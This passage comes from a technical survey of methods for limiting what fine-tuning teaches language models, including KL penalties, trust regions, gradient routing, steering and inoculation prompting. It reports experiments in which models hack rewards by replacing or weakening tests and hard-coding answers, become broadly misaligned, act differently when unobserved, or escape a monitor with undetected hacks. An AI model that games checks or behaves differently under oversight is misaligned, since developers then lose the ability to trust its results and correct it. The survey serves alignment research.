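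The first weights in this sequence are 0.71 from the starting point, well outside the limit. The method is designed to produce a final model that satisfies the limit, but the weights can exceed it during training.

### How fixed penalties fail

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning*, make three objections to using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. The most basic is that sometimes no penalty coefficient gives the constrained solution. They minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. For ε = 0.5 the solution is x = π/6, where cos x is 0.87. The penalised loss, cos x + c·sin x, is lowest at one end of the interval for every c. The minimum is at π/2 if c is below 1, where sin x is 1 and exceeds the limit, and at 0 if c is above 1, where sin x is 0 but cos x is 1, higher than it needs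 to be. Penalties can miss the solution in this way whenever the trade-off between loss and constraint is not convex, as is often the case in neural networks.

Even when a suitable coefficient exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small image classifier to use at most half its weights. They searched for a coefficient by repeatedly halving an interval and needed seven complete runs to get within one percentage point of the target. In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of the 20 penalty coefficients they tried met the target, but the Lagrangian method met it with 15 of the same 20 values as the multiplier's step size. Its accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the closest penalised model. This test used only 400 data points, and they accept that a finer search might have found a working coefficient.

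The remaining objection to fixed penalties is that they make developers less accountable. If a language model must give no unsafe answers, a fixed penalty still lets training trade a few unsafe answers for more helpfulness. A developer who lowers the penalty coefficient relaxes the requirement, but the change looks like routine tuning. Under an explicit constraint, the developer would have to raise the stated limit, ε, and the change would be visible.

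Ramirez and colleagues list larger projects that have used the Lagrangian method to control the number of active weights in networks trained on the large image collection ImageNet, enforce fairness across 100 sub-groups, and keep language models within safety thresholds. In their own two timing tests, the method lengthened a run by 5.2% and 1.6%.

With this method, the weights and the multiplier can cycle or diverge instead of converging. On the cosine problem, the plain version either oscillated or got stuck at an endpoint. Only a damped version found the solution, and damping adds settings to tune. In large networks, each batch of data gives only a noisy estimate of g, so the multiplier may never settle. A model can also satisfy the limit on its training data but break it on new inputs, although this can happen with a penalty too. Ramirez and colleagues still recommend penalties for preferences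 where no particular threshold matters.

An objective can outweigh a penalty. In a robot control experiment, *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) set a KL target of 0.1 on two tasks. A method with the limit built into its update stayed close to the target, while a version with an added KL penalty drifted well above it and succeeded less often.

### The optimum of reward minus KL

The most common limit on drift in language models is a penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model trains to raise the predicted reward. Developers usually subtract β times the KL divergence from the reference model. For one prompt, let p₀(y) be the reference model's probability of answer y, p(y) the trained model's probability and r(y) the reward. Training maximises:

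J(p) = Σ p(y)·r(y) − β·Σ p(y)·ln(p(y)/p₀(y))

To find the optimum, define a new distribution p*:

p*(y) = p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The number Z is the sum of p₀(y)·exp(r(y)/β) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β·ln(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β·ln Z. Substituting this into J cancels p₀ and leaves:

J(p) = β·ln Z − β·KL(p‖p*)

Z does not depend on p, and the divergence is zero only when p equals p*. The best model is therefore the reference model with each answer's probability reweighted by exp(r/β).

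Suppose the reference model gives a misleading answer with probability 0.01, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 while scoring everything else 0. The optimal model then gives the misleading answer 11% of the time with β = 2 and 60% of the time with β = 1. The penalty completely rules out only answers that the reference model never gives.

The usual KL penalty is part of the objective and not a constraint on the training path, because the path does not appear in this formula. Two runs that end at the same model have the same final penalty, even if one passed through a very different model on the way. The penalty's gradient influences each update, but the penalty does not rule out any path.

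The formula also assumes a fixed reference model. *Drifting Field Policy* (2026) applies it in repeated rounds and measures drift from an earlier version of the model being trained. A penalty with a moving reference slows drift but doesn't cap it. If each round's result becomes the next reference and the reward stays the same, k rounds multiply the original probabilities by exp(k·r/β). In the example with β = 2, the misleading answer's probability rises from 1% to 11% after one round, 60% after two and 95% after three.

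### TRPO, PPO and early stopping

Some reinforcement learning algorithms limit each update directly. They adjust a policy, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions; for a language model, the actions are tokens. The algorithm estimates how much an update will help from samples that the old policy produced, and the estimate is reliable only for policies close to the old one. This neighbourhood is the trust region. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2015, solves a constrained problem at every update:

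maximise the estimated improvement subject to KL(old policy‖new policy) ≤ δ

*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) restates the guarantee behind TRPO, which is that the new policy's true performance is at least its estimated performance minus a constant times the largest KL divergence on any prompt. TRPO constrains the average divergence instead, so the guarantee doesn't carry over exactly.

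TRPO needs information about curvature, which is expensive to compute in large networks. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from 2017, is a cheaper replacement and has become the standard choice for language models. For each sampled token, it calculates the ratio ρ of the token's new probability to its old one, and the advantage A, an estimate of how much better than average the result was. With a common setting, PPO maximises the average of:

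min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2)·A)

The clip function replaces ρ with the nearest number between 0.8 and 1.2. If A is positive, raising ρ above 1.2 brings no further gain, so that token stops contributing to the gradient. But updates from other tokens change the same weights and can push ρ further. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) notes that clipping neither strictly bounds ρ nor enforces a defined limit on divergence.

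The ratio is also a poor guide to how much the policy has changed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares two changes. Raising a rare token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it. Lowering a common token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of 0.81, which PPO allows. If all other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the first change gives a divergence of about 0.0095 nats and the second 0.18, about 19 times as much. Qi and colleagues replaced the ratio test with a direct estimate of divergence, and report faster and steadier training of a model with 30 billion weights.

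Early stopping limits total drift over the whole training run. The developer measures drift from the original model during training and keeps the last checkpoint within the limit. This is a path constraint because the result is whichever model training had reached at that point.

### Why small steps can add up to large drift

Both TRPO and PPO compare each new policy with a recent one, so neither fixes the distance from the original model. Suppose each of 100 updates has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. For small changes, the divergence is about half the squared length of the step, if the Fisher information defines length. Total drift therefore depends on how the steps combine:

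total KL ≈ ½ × (length of the sum of all steps)²

If the steps point in unrelated directions, they are perpendicular on average, so their squared lengths add up and the total is 100 × 0.01 = 1 nat. If they all point the same way, their sum is 100 times as long as one step, so the total is 100² × 0.01 = 100 nats. Even if the cosine of the angle between any two steps is only 0.1, the total is about 11 nats.

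This is a local estimate, since the Fisher information changes as the weights move. It is exact for a normal distribution with a fixed spread and a moving mean, so the 100-nat case can occur. To guarantee a total of at most 1 nat over 100 steps, whatever their directions, each step would have to stay below 0.0001 nats.

Measurements suggest that the steps in real training runs point in the same direction to a considerable degree. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models with PPO and no KL penalty, and found that divergence from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, as expected when steps point the same way. A proof in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) therefore relies on the drift a run actually accumulates, not on the clipping of each step.

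### Overoptimisation of a reward model

Gao and colleagues wanted to know how far a model can safely train against an imperfect reward. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its choices. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies and recorded the "gold" score from the large reward model.

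The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score after reinforcement learning followed the curve:

R(d) = d·(α − β·ln d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data, and β is not the penalty coefficient. The score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the score peaked later and higher. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

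Adding a KL penalty had an effect like early stopping. It made training settle earlier but did not improve the gold score at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. They also found that equal KL budgets can allow different amounts of optimisation, since reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

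How large the budget should be depends on the preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a bound for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. For a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, the average gain in true reward is at most:

σ·√(2·min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

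Here p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first part of the bound means that doubling the gain takes four times the drift. The second part means that, once M is large, doubling the data adds only about 0.7 nats to the useful budget. In experiments where a reward model with 70 billion weights stood in for people, the law explained 97% to 99% of the variation, and it also held when the comparisons contained random errors. Neither study covers systematic differences between people's judgements and what they want.

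### When errors have heavy tails

A small KL divergence doesn't always limit the damage from a faulty reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the reward as the sum of true utility and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, extreme errors are common enough that a policy can earn an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence, without any gain in utility. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

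Suppose the reference policy produces an error above t with probability 1/t², so errors above one million have probability 10⁻¹². Raising that probability to 10⁻⁵ adds at least 10 to the average reward (10⁻⁵ × 10⁶), with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. Rarer, larger errors can give the same gain with less divergence, so any KL budget above zero would allow it.

If the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, the penalty works much better. Kwa and colleagues prove that utility then grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that utility is also light-tailed and has no upper bound. They examined two open reward models and found mostly light tails. For one of them, a search for high-scoring text found an answer that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Giving this answer 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward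 by only about 0.02. However, they doubt that real errors are independent of utility. Their theorem on harmful low-KL policies also shows only that such policies exist, not that training would find them. A reward with an upper bound rules out this failure.

### Drift and forgetting

Models that drift less also tend to retain more of their older abilities. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning without a KL penalty to supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. At similar performance on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had lost much less of their earlier ability.

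The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. It explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a small image-recognition experiment. In the image experiment, the total change in the weights explained 34%, or 58% when weighted by Fisher information. A developer can measure the KL divergence during fine-tuning without data from older tasks.

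Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself generates. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.6 and two right answers with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1. Rewarding correct answers shifts the probabilities of the two right ones towards 0.75 and 0.25. The resulting model has a divergence of 0.92 nats from the old one, the smallest possible for a model that is always right. Supervised training on only the rarer right answer leads to a divergence of 2.30 nats. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to minimise divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

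*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also credits on-policy data more than KL penalties. But *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) found that on-policy data had no consistent advantage when training weaker models to imitate a stronger one, and that the learning rate determined how much the models forgot. The relation between drift and forgetting doesn't depend on which paper is right, but Shenfeld and colleagues have no explanation for it and did not test it in the largest models.

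Elastic Weight Consolidation, introduced in 2017, tries to prevent forgetting with a penalty on the weights:

(λ/2)·Σ Fᵢ·(wᵢ − w₀ᵢ)²

Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i on the old task. Moving a weight with F = 100 by 0.1 adds the same penalty as moving a weight with F = 1 by 1. Half the Fisher information times the squared change approximates KL divergence, so the penalty is a stand-in for KL on the old task that takes little compute. It ignores interactions between weights, and the values of Fᵢ become outdated as training moves the weights away from w₀.

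### Narrow misalignment and constraints that end

A KL penalty can also determine which of several behaviours a model learns from the same data. In the research update *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues tried to train a model that gives bad medical advice but behaves normally otherwise. Ordinary fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of bad advice produced emergent misalignment instead: the model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

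Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not solve the problem. Models still became broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad advice. When the share of bad advice was low enough to remove broad misalignment, the models gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time, so they had hardly learned the task.

The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the medical examples for other fields, such as finance, with both good and bad answers. During training, they penalised KL divergence from the original chat model on these examples. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general test questions. The penalty worked for LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32 and for a steering vector, a single trained vector added to the activations of one layer.

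With a weaker penalty, some models appeared to have no general misalignment in ordinary tests, but it emerged when the researchers scaled up the trained weights. These models had learned the general behaviour, but too weakly for the tests to detect.

Soligo and colleagues next found that the general solution reached a lower loss on the medical data than the narrow one, with smaller weight changes, and was more robust to random noise in its weights. But its KL divergence from the original model was about twice as large, even on medical questions. A limit on the size of the weight change would therefore favour the general solution, which is broadly misaligned, while a limit on KL divergence would favour the narrow one.

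One of the researchers suggested that the general solution fits better because a narrow model must recognise medical questions before it gives bad advice, and a single failure to do so raises the loss more than many slightly imperfect predictions. A reader objected that models can easily tell when a question is medical, and the researchers have not settled this point.

Removing the KL penalty from narrowly misaligned models and continuing training made both the steering vectors and the LoRA models return to the general solution and become broadly misaligned again. The update doesn't state how much further training this took.

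The two-weight model shows when a constraint's effect lasts after the constraint is removed. If training freezes y and reaches (1, 0), unfreezing y changes nothing, because the loss and its gradient are already zero there. If a penalty with λ = 1 holds the weights at (0.33, 0.33), removing it lets training move them to (0.5, 0.5). The narrow solution resembles the second case, since other weights still gave a lower loss. A developer who relies on such a penalty must keep it in every later run that pushes the weights in the same direction, and cannot impose it on people who fine-tune published weights. The experiment continued with the same kind of harmful data, so it doesn't show that unrelated training would also bring the misalignment back.

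*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about how long such changes last. In its experiments, a few good examples at first seemed to remove emergent misalignment almost at once, but much of this effect came from differences in answer length. With lengths equalised, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

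## Letting each example change only some of the weights

A KL penalty restrains a behaviour only while the penalty is applied. Another approach controls where the network stores what it learns, so that the developer can later delete the part that holds the unwanted behaviour.

### Freezing and low rank

The simplest version freezes the existing weights and trains a new module, as LoRA does. Removing the product BA that LoRA adds restores the original model exactly, but also removes everything useful the model learned in fine-tuning.

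A low rank rules out some changes to a layer. At rank 1, BA is a column b multiplied by a row a, so adding it changes the layer's output for an input h by (a·h)b. Every input moves the output along the same line, and only the distance varies. With a = (1, 2) and b = (1, 0), the outputs for the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) change by (1, 0) and (2, 0). No rank-1 addition could change them by (1, 0) and (0, 1).

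The rank doesn't limit how large b is or how it affects the model's behaviour, so even the rank-1 LoRAs of Edward Turner and colleagues (2025) could produce emergent misalignment. In the 32-billion-weight model Drake and Eberstadt tested, broad misalignment was highest at rank 1 and fell almost to zero as they raised the rank to 64. The higher-rank models also answered more questions with code, but misalignment fell even among coherent prose answers, from 15.8% to 3.1%. A 14-billion-weight model didn't show this pattern. Freezing selected weights can fail too, as it did with the safety-critical weights Wei and colleagues studied.

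### Gradient routing

Freezing applies one rule to all the training data. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in *Gradient Routing*, applies a different rule to each kind of example. Their procedure for removing knowledge has four steps:

1. The developer labels as many examples of the unwanted knowledge as possible.
2. The developer adds extra neurons to some layers.
3. During training, all neurons help to compute the output, but a mask reduces or blocks the changes that labelled examples make to the original neurons in those layers. Unlabelled examples can change everything.
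4. After training, the developer deletes the extra neurons and briefly fine-tunes the rest to repair the damage.

In a 2024 talk on *Gradient Routing*, Alex Turner explained that one might prefer routing to a penalty because penalising a capability can give the model an incentive to keep it without showing it. Routing lets the model learn the capability but controls where in the network it is learned.

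Suppose a layer has a weight r that the developer will keep and a weight f that the developer will delete. Both respond to the same feature, which is present in every story about forests. The output for such a story is r + f, the target is 1 and the loss is ½(r + f − 1)². Training starts at r = f = 0 with a step size of 0.1. A labelled story gives the gradient (−1, −1), which the mask (0, 1) reduces to (0, −1), so only f changes and the weights become (0, 0.1). The next story is unlabelled, so its gradient of (−0.9, −0.9) changes both weights, to (0.09, 0.19). If labelled and unlabelled stories keep alternating, the weights converge to about (0.32, 0.68). Deleting f then leaves an output of 0.32. If the developer had discarded the labelled half of the stories and trained only r on the rest, r would have converged to 1.

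Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. The removable part already predicts part of the correct output for an unlabelled example, so the rest of the network has less error to correct and learns less. In a deeper network, the effect can reinforce itself because the gradient for a neuron's outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's activation. A neuron that already responds strongly to forests therefore receives larger updates from the next forest story.

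Absorption matters because developers can rarely label every example. Filtering removes only the examples that a classifier finds, so the model still learns from those the classifier misses. Absorption requires the removable part to be active on unlabelled examples. In an alternative design that used separate sub-networks for labelled and unlabelled stories, absorption disappeared.

### The experiments of 2024

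In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a language model with 303 million weights and routed only the token "California" to one dimension of its activations. That dimension also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

For their main comparison, they trained a model with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove its knowledge of forests. They treated a story as unwanted if it contained a word such as "tree" or "forest", which 20% did. When every unwanted story was labelled, filtering was the most resistant to relearning. When some labels were missing, routing did better than filtering, both directly after deletion and after retraining on 64 forest stories. But routing lowered performance on other stories, and routing more data lowered it further.

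They also routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers of a 0.7-billion-weight model. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. Brief fine-tuning repaired most of the general damage. After retraining on two biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on hazardous biology texts but only 0.03 above it on web text, so some of the removal was specific to biology.

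The last test used reinforcement learning in a small grid, where an agent could reach a diamond, which the developers wanted, or a ghost, which they didn't. The reward function distinguished between them only in episodes with oversight, and the agent could observe whether an episode had it. Ordinary training taught the agent to avoid the ghost under oversight and to seek it otherwise if it was nearby. With routing, the overseen episodes trained separate diamond and ghost modules. When the researchers used only the diamond module, 5% oversight gave results comparable to those of other methods with six times as much.

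### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, found two weaknesses in the original mask, which blocks the gradient at a neuron's output. The gradient for the neuron's outgoing weights doesn't pass through that point, so labelled examples can still change them. Earlier layers, meanwhile, lose part of the gradient they need. Selective gradient masking computes the full gradient first, then sets the entries for all the kept weights to zero. It also uses examples that a classifier confidently labels as harmless:

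| Examples | Removable part when computing the output | Weights that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unwanted | On | Removable only |
| Labelled harmless | Off | Kept only |
| Unlabelled | On | All |

Training with the removable part off prepares the network for the deletion.

Shilov and colleagues first trained a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish children's stories, then tried to remove its knowledge of Spanish. The removable part was one attention head out of 32 and 64 neurons out of 2,048 in each layer. They measured leakage as the number of Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to match the remaining weights' loss on Spanish, divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the remaining weights did only as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%.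 Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell as model size rose from 8 million to 64 million weights.

They also looked for absorption by measuring a trained model's gradients with the masks switched off. Spanish text mainly updated the removable weights, as expected if absorption occurs. But the kept weights received gradients of similar size from both languages, so gradient size alone doesn't explain why so little Spanish leaked into them.

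A second test, with natural labelling errors, used a 254-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia. The aim was to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter removed only the articles classified as biology, while a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives each loss as a compute penalty, which is how much less computation an ordinary model would have needed to do equally well.

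| Measure | Selective masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on related subjects | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| Penalty on general knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |
| Fine-tuning steps to relearn biology | 350 | 325 | 350 |

On biology itself, the penalty was 99% with masking and 95% to 96% with the filters. The filters did better than ordinary training on general knowledge because they spent the saved computation on more general text. (Elsewhere the paper gives masking's general penalty as 6%.)

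Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which corrupts a finished model's internal representations of unwanted material, resisted relearning for only 50 steps. Masking's resistance might come partly from the masked model being weaker overall, so Shilov and colleagues repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had cut short to match the masked model's poorer general knowledge. The masked model relearned biology about as slowly as the weakly filtered one.

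Strict masking has a drawback for developers who also want a full version for trusted users, because the model was already poor at biology before deletion, with a penalty of 85%. A looser mask reduced this to 30%, while the penalty after deletion was still 88%. These models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities, so all the results measure loss. Deletion also can't stop a user from supplying the missing information in a prompt.

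### Removable modules in larger models

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave each restricted subject, such as virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics, its own module, so that one training run could produce versions of the model for different users. They deliberately left the separation incomplete. In a model with 800 million weights, text on a restricted subject also updated the shared weights half the time. More sharing improves performance on the subject but weakens the isolation.

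In models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, removing a module had nearly the same effect as training without its data, and the loss of the removed capability grew with model size. Even when removal succeeds, the model keeps whatever it learned from the other data. In an experiment with children's stories, a model with the module for one story category removed performed as well on that category as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model trained without those stories matched an ordinary model at 65%. The relearning tests on the restricted subjects used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more.

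These methods must apply their masks from the start of pre-training. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, try to move knowledge that a mixture-of-experts model already has. They copy the experts that the model uses more on hazardous text than on general text, then scale down the originals. Further training on hazardous text changes only the copies, while general text trains the original experts with the copies switched off. No training reinforces the hazardous knowledge in the originals, so it fades.

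In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, removing the copies lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge, by 48.4 points. Accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, changed by less than 3 points. Some hazardous knowledge stayed in the original experts and in the frozen attention layers, so Jin and colleagues also apply a light version of RMU to remove it.

Further fine-tuning on 250 million tokens raised the WMDP-Bio accuracy of the model with removable experts from 32.4% to 42.8%. The same measure rose from 44.1% to 78.3% in a model treated with RMU alone, near the original 83.2%. However, the developer reattaches the removable experts for this stage and deletes them again before release. The result therefore concerns the developer's own later training. Outsiders who fine-tune the released model would not have those experts to absorb what it relearns.

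### Routing reward hacking

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tried to isolate a disposition rather than a subject such as forests, Spanish or biology. The disposition was reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways the developer didn't intend. Their method adds two small modules to a frozen model, one to keep and one to delete. The model attempts each task with both modules on, and a monitor checks the attempt for hacks. A flagged attempt updates only the removable module, with its gradient doubled, while an unflagged attempt updates both. At intervals, the model also trains with only the kept module on, usually on tasks that offer no opportunity to hack.

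The monitor never changes the reward. Doubling the gradient keeps flagged attempts from having less influence on the model, which would make the monitor act as a hidden penalty. Adam's rescaling could cancel the doubling, so Ward and colleagues base the rescaling on the size of the unmasked gradients. Flagged attempts therefore still affect the size of the kept module's steps, although they add nothing to its gradient. They also influence the kept module indirectly by shaping the removable module, which helps produce the attempts from which both modules learn.

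In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved arithmetic puzzles and returned both its solution and the code that tested it. The monitor recognised only one kind of hack, replacing the test with one that always passes. Penalising flagged attempts eliminated that hack, but the model learned to delete a rule from the test instead, and did so in about 26% of attempts. With routing, the full model hacked in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the module reduced the rate to 1.6%, below the 4.7% at the start, and the model solved roughly 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. When both modules were updated on every attempt and one was then deleted, the model still hacked in about 22% of attempts, so the deletion alone doesn't explain the result. In a variant where only half the puzzles allowed hacking, changing the training prompt worked as well as routing.

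This experiment barely tests absorption, because the undetectable hacks never became common during training. The model was already earning its reward with detectable hacks, so it had little to gain from undetectable ones. In some simpler tasks, a model with 135 million weights used undetectable hacks throughout training, and deletion still removed most hacking. But in those tasks the kept module also received some direct training with a penalty for flagged hacks. Ward and colleagues call their evidence for absorption weak, and in exploratory tests they did not find the clear separation of gradients that Shilov and colleagues had reported.

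They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained hacks, with labels on only a fifth of the hacked ones. When prompted to hack, the finished model did so in none of 99 tasks, compared with about 30% for a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Without that prompt, most methods had low hacking rates and the comparison was unclear. Each method had only one training run.

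### Labels for a disposition

A mask on the gradient is easy to enforce and adds little computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the unwanted behaviour ends up only in the masked part. That has to be tested, and a low score after deleting that part shows it only for the inputs tested.

The evidence on reward hacking is mixed. With the removable module on, the puzzle-trained model also cheated on programming problems by writing the expected answers into its code, a hack that the puzzles didn't allow. It used this or another hack in 39.6% of attempts, compared with 11.5% for the original model, and deleting the module lowered the rate to 9.9%. The module had therefore stored something more general than a single hack. But in four of five versions with less familiar prompts, the module hardly raised the hacking rate, so what it stored was still tied to the style of the training tasks.

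Routing can also isolate too much or too little. Useful skills may end up in the removable module, since unflagged attempts update it too. If the model hacks in every attempt, it never produces an honest solution to learn from. In two of the six simpler tasks, performance after the module was deleted was near zero unless training had included periods with only the kept module on. Deleting the module may also fail to remove undetectable hacks if they have little in common with the detectable ones.

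Dispositions are harder to label than subjects. A list of 20 words was enough to mark much of virology, whereas recognising a hack requires judging what the developer intended. Absorption can extend incomplete labels to similar cases, but it needs some correctly labelled examples to start from. Monitoring behaviour alone would not provide them for a deceptively aligned model of the kind Hubinger described, because such a model behaves well throughout training.

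## Changing the forward pass so that a trait is not learned

During training, three methods from 2025 change the forward pass, the computation that turns an input into an output. The optimiser follows the resulting gradient without restriction, and the developer removes the change when training ends. Unlike gradient routing, these methods need no labels on the training examples, only a description of the unwanted behaviour or a direction in the network's activations that represents it.

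### Deleting or adding a direction

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, deletes an unwanted concept from the activations. If a direction v of length 1 represents the concept, the network replaces each activation h with:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

If a layer's activation is h = (3, 2) and the concept's direction is v = (0, 1), ablation passes (3, 0) to the later layers. Training can't lower the loss by making those layers respond to the concept along v, and the gradient that reaches earlier layers has no component along v. Projecting a gradient uses the same formula but doesn't change the predictions made in the forward pass, whereas ablation makes the network predict the training data without the concept. The aim is to change how the model generalises.

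Preventative steering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in the same year, adds the concept instead:

h′ = h + εv

To find v for a trait such as malice, the developer has a language model answer questions as a malicious assistant, and then in the opposite role. The vector v is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets of answers. The number ε sets the strength.

A model with two parameters shows why adding a trait during training can keep the model from learning it. Let a be the model's skill and b its level of the trait, both starting at 0. The training data show both at level 1, so the loss is ½(a − 1)² + ½(b − 1)², and ordinary training raises both to 1. If the forward pass adds ε to b, the gradient for b becomes b + ε − 1. With ε = 1, this gradient is zero at the start, so b never moves. With ε = 2, it starts positive, and training lowers b to −1. In both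 cases a still rises to 1, so once ε is removed, the model has the skill and no more of the trait than it started with.

### Asking for the trait in the prompt

Inoculation prompting needs no access to activations. The developer takes pairs of a prompt x and a response y, adds a request for the unwanted trait to each prompt to make x′, and fine-tunes the model on the pairs (x′, y). After training, users give the model ordinary prompts without the request. Two groups developed the method at the same time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inoculation Prompting* that it requires no extra data, unlike mixing in good examples, and no new objective, unlike adding a KL penalty.

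In their simplest test, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When each training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English after training and still often used capitals, though less than when trained without that sentence.

The method also worked against emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code, on reward hacking and on eccentric tastes in art and music, each of which made the models broadly misaligned. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced this misalignment in all three cases. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. For example, the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code.

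Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small Qwen model on programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. They added instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case" to the training prompts. With two of the four instructions they tried, the trained model solved more problems correctly than the original model, even though every training example was a hack. The method also reduced flattery of users, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews.

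Both groups used only supervised fine-tuning. In the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to hack rewards in production reinforcement learning. The hacking led to broader misalignment, which inoculation prompting reduced. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduces both findings in an open-source environment, with four or five training runs per setting. It also reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents failed as a substitute for the prompt, although behavioural tests suggested that the model had accepted the belief the documents were meant to implant.

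### Why a request can prevent learning

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. Suppose a model shows the trait with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Training on a response that shows the trait gives the loss −ln p, whose gradient with respect to z has size 1 − p. This size is 0.99 when p is 0.01, but falls to 0.1 if the prompt raises p to 0.9, so the same example pushes the model towards the trait about a tenth as hard.

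The wording experiments support this account. A prompt saying that the model's code often contains a subtle error reduced emergent misalignment, while a similar prompt that didn't mention an error had no such effect. In another test, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then inoculated the model against Spanish. The effect was weaker in a parallel test with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

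Wichers and colleagues found that prompts which brought out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually gave better protection against learning it. The correlation was between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth, no prompt made the untrained model hack, yet the prompts still reduced the hacking it learned. The explanation fits this case only if the prompts did make hacks more likely, but by too little to show in sampled answers.

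A developer must know the unwanted trait in advance, and small changes in a prompt's wording can affect how well it works. For example, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" protected against flattery much better than "Respond as if the above solution is correct". Wichers and colleagues also saw signs that protection weakens over longer training, and two of their six models became more willing to misbehave on request. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to bring out bad advice often failed, perhaps because the models refused them.

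### When the trait returns

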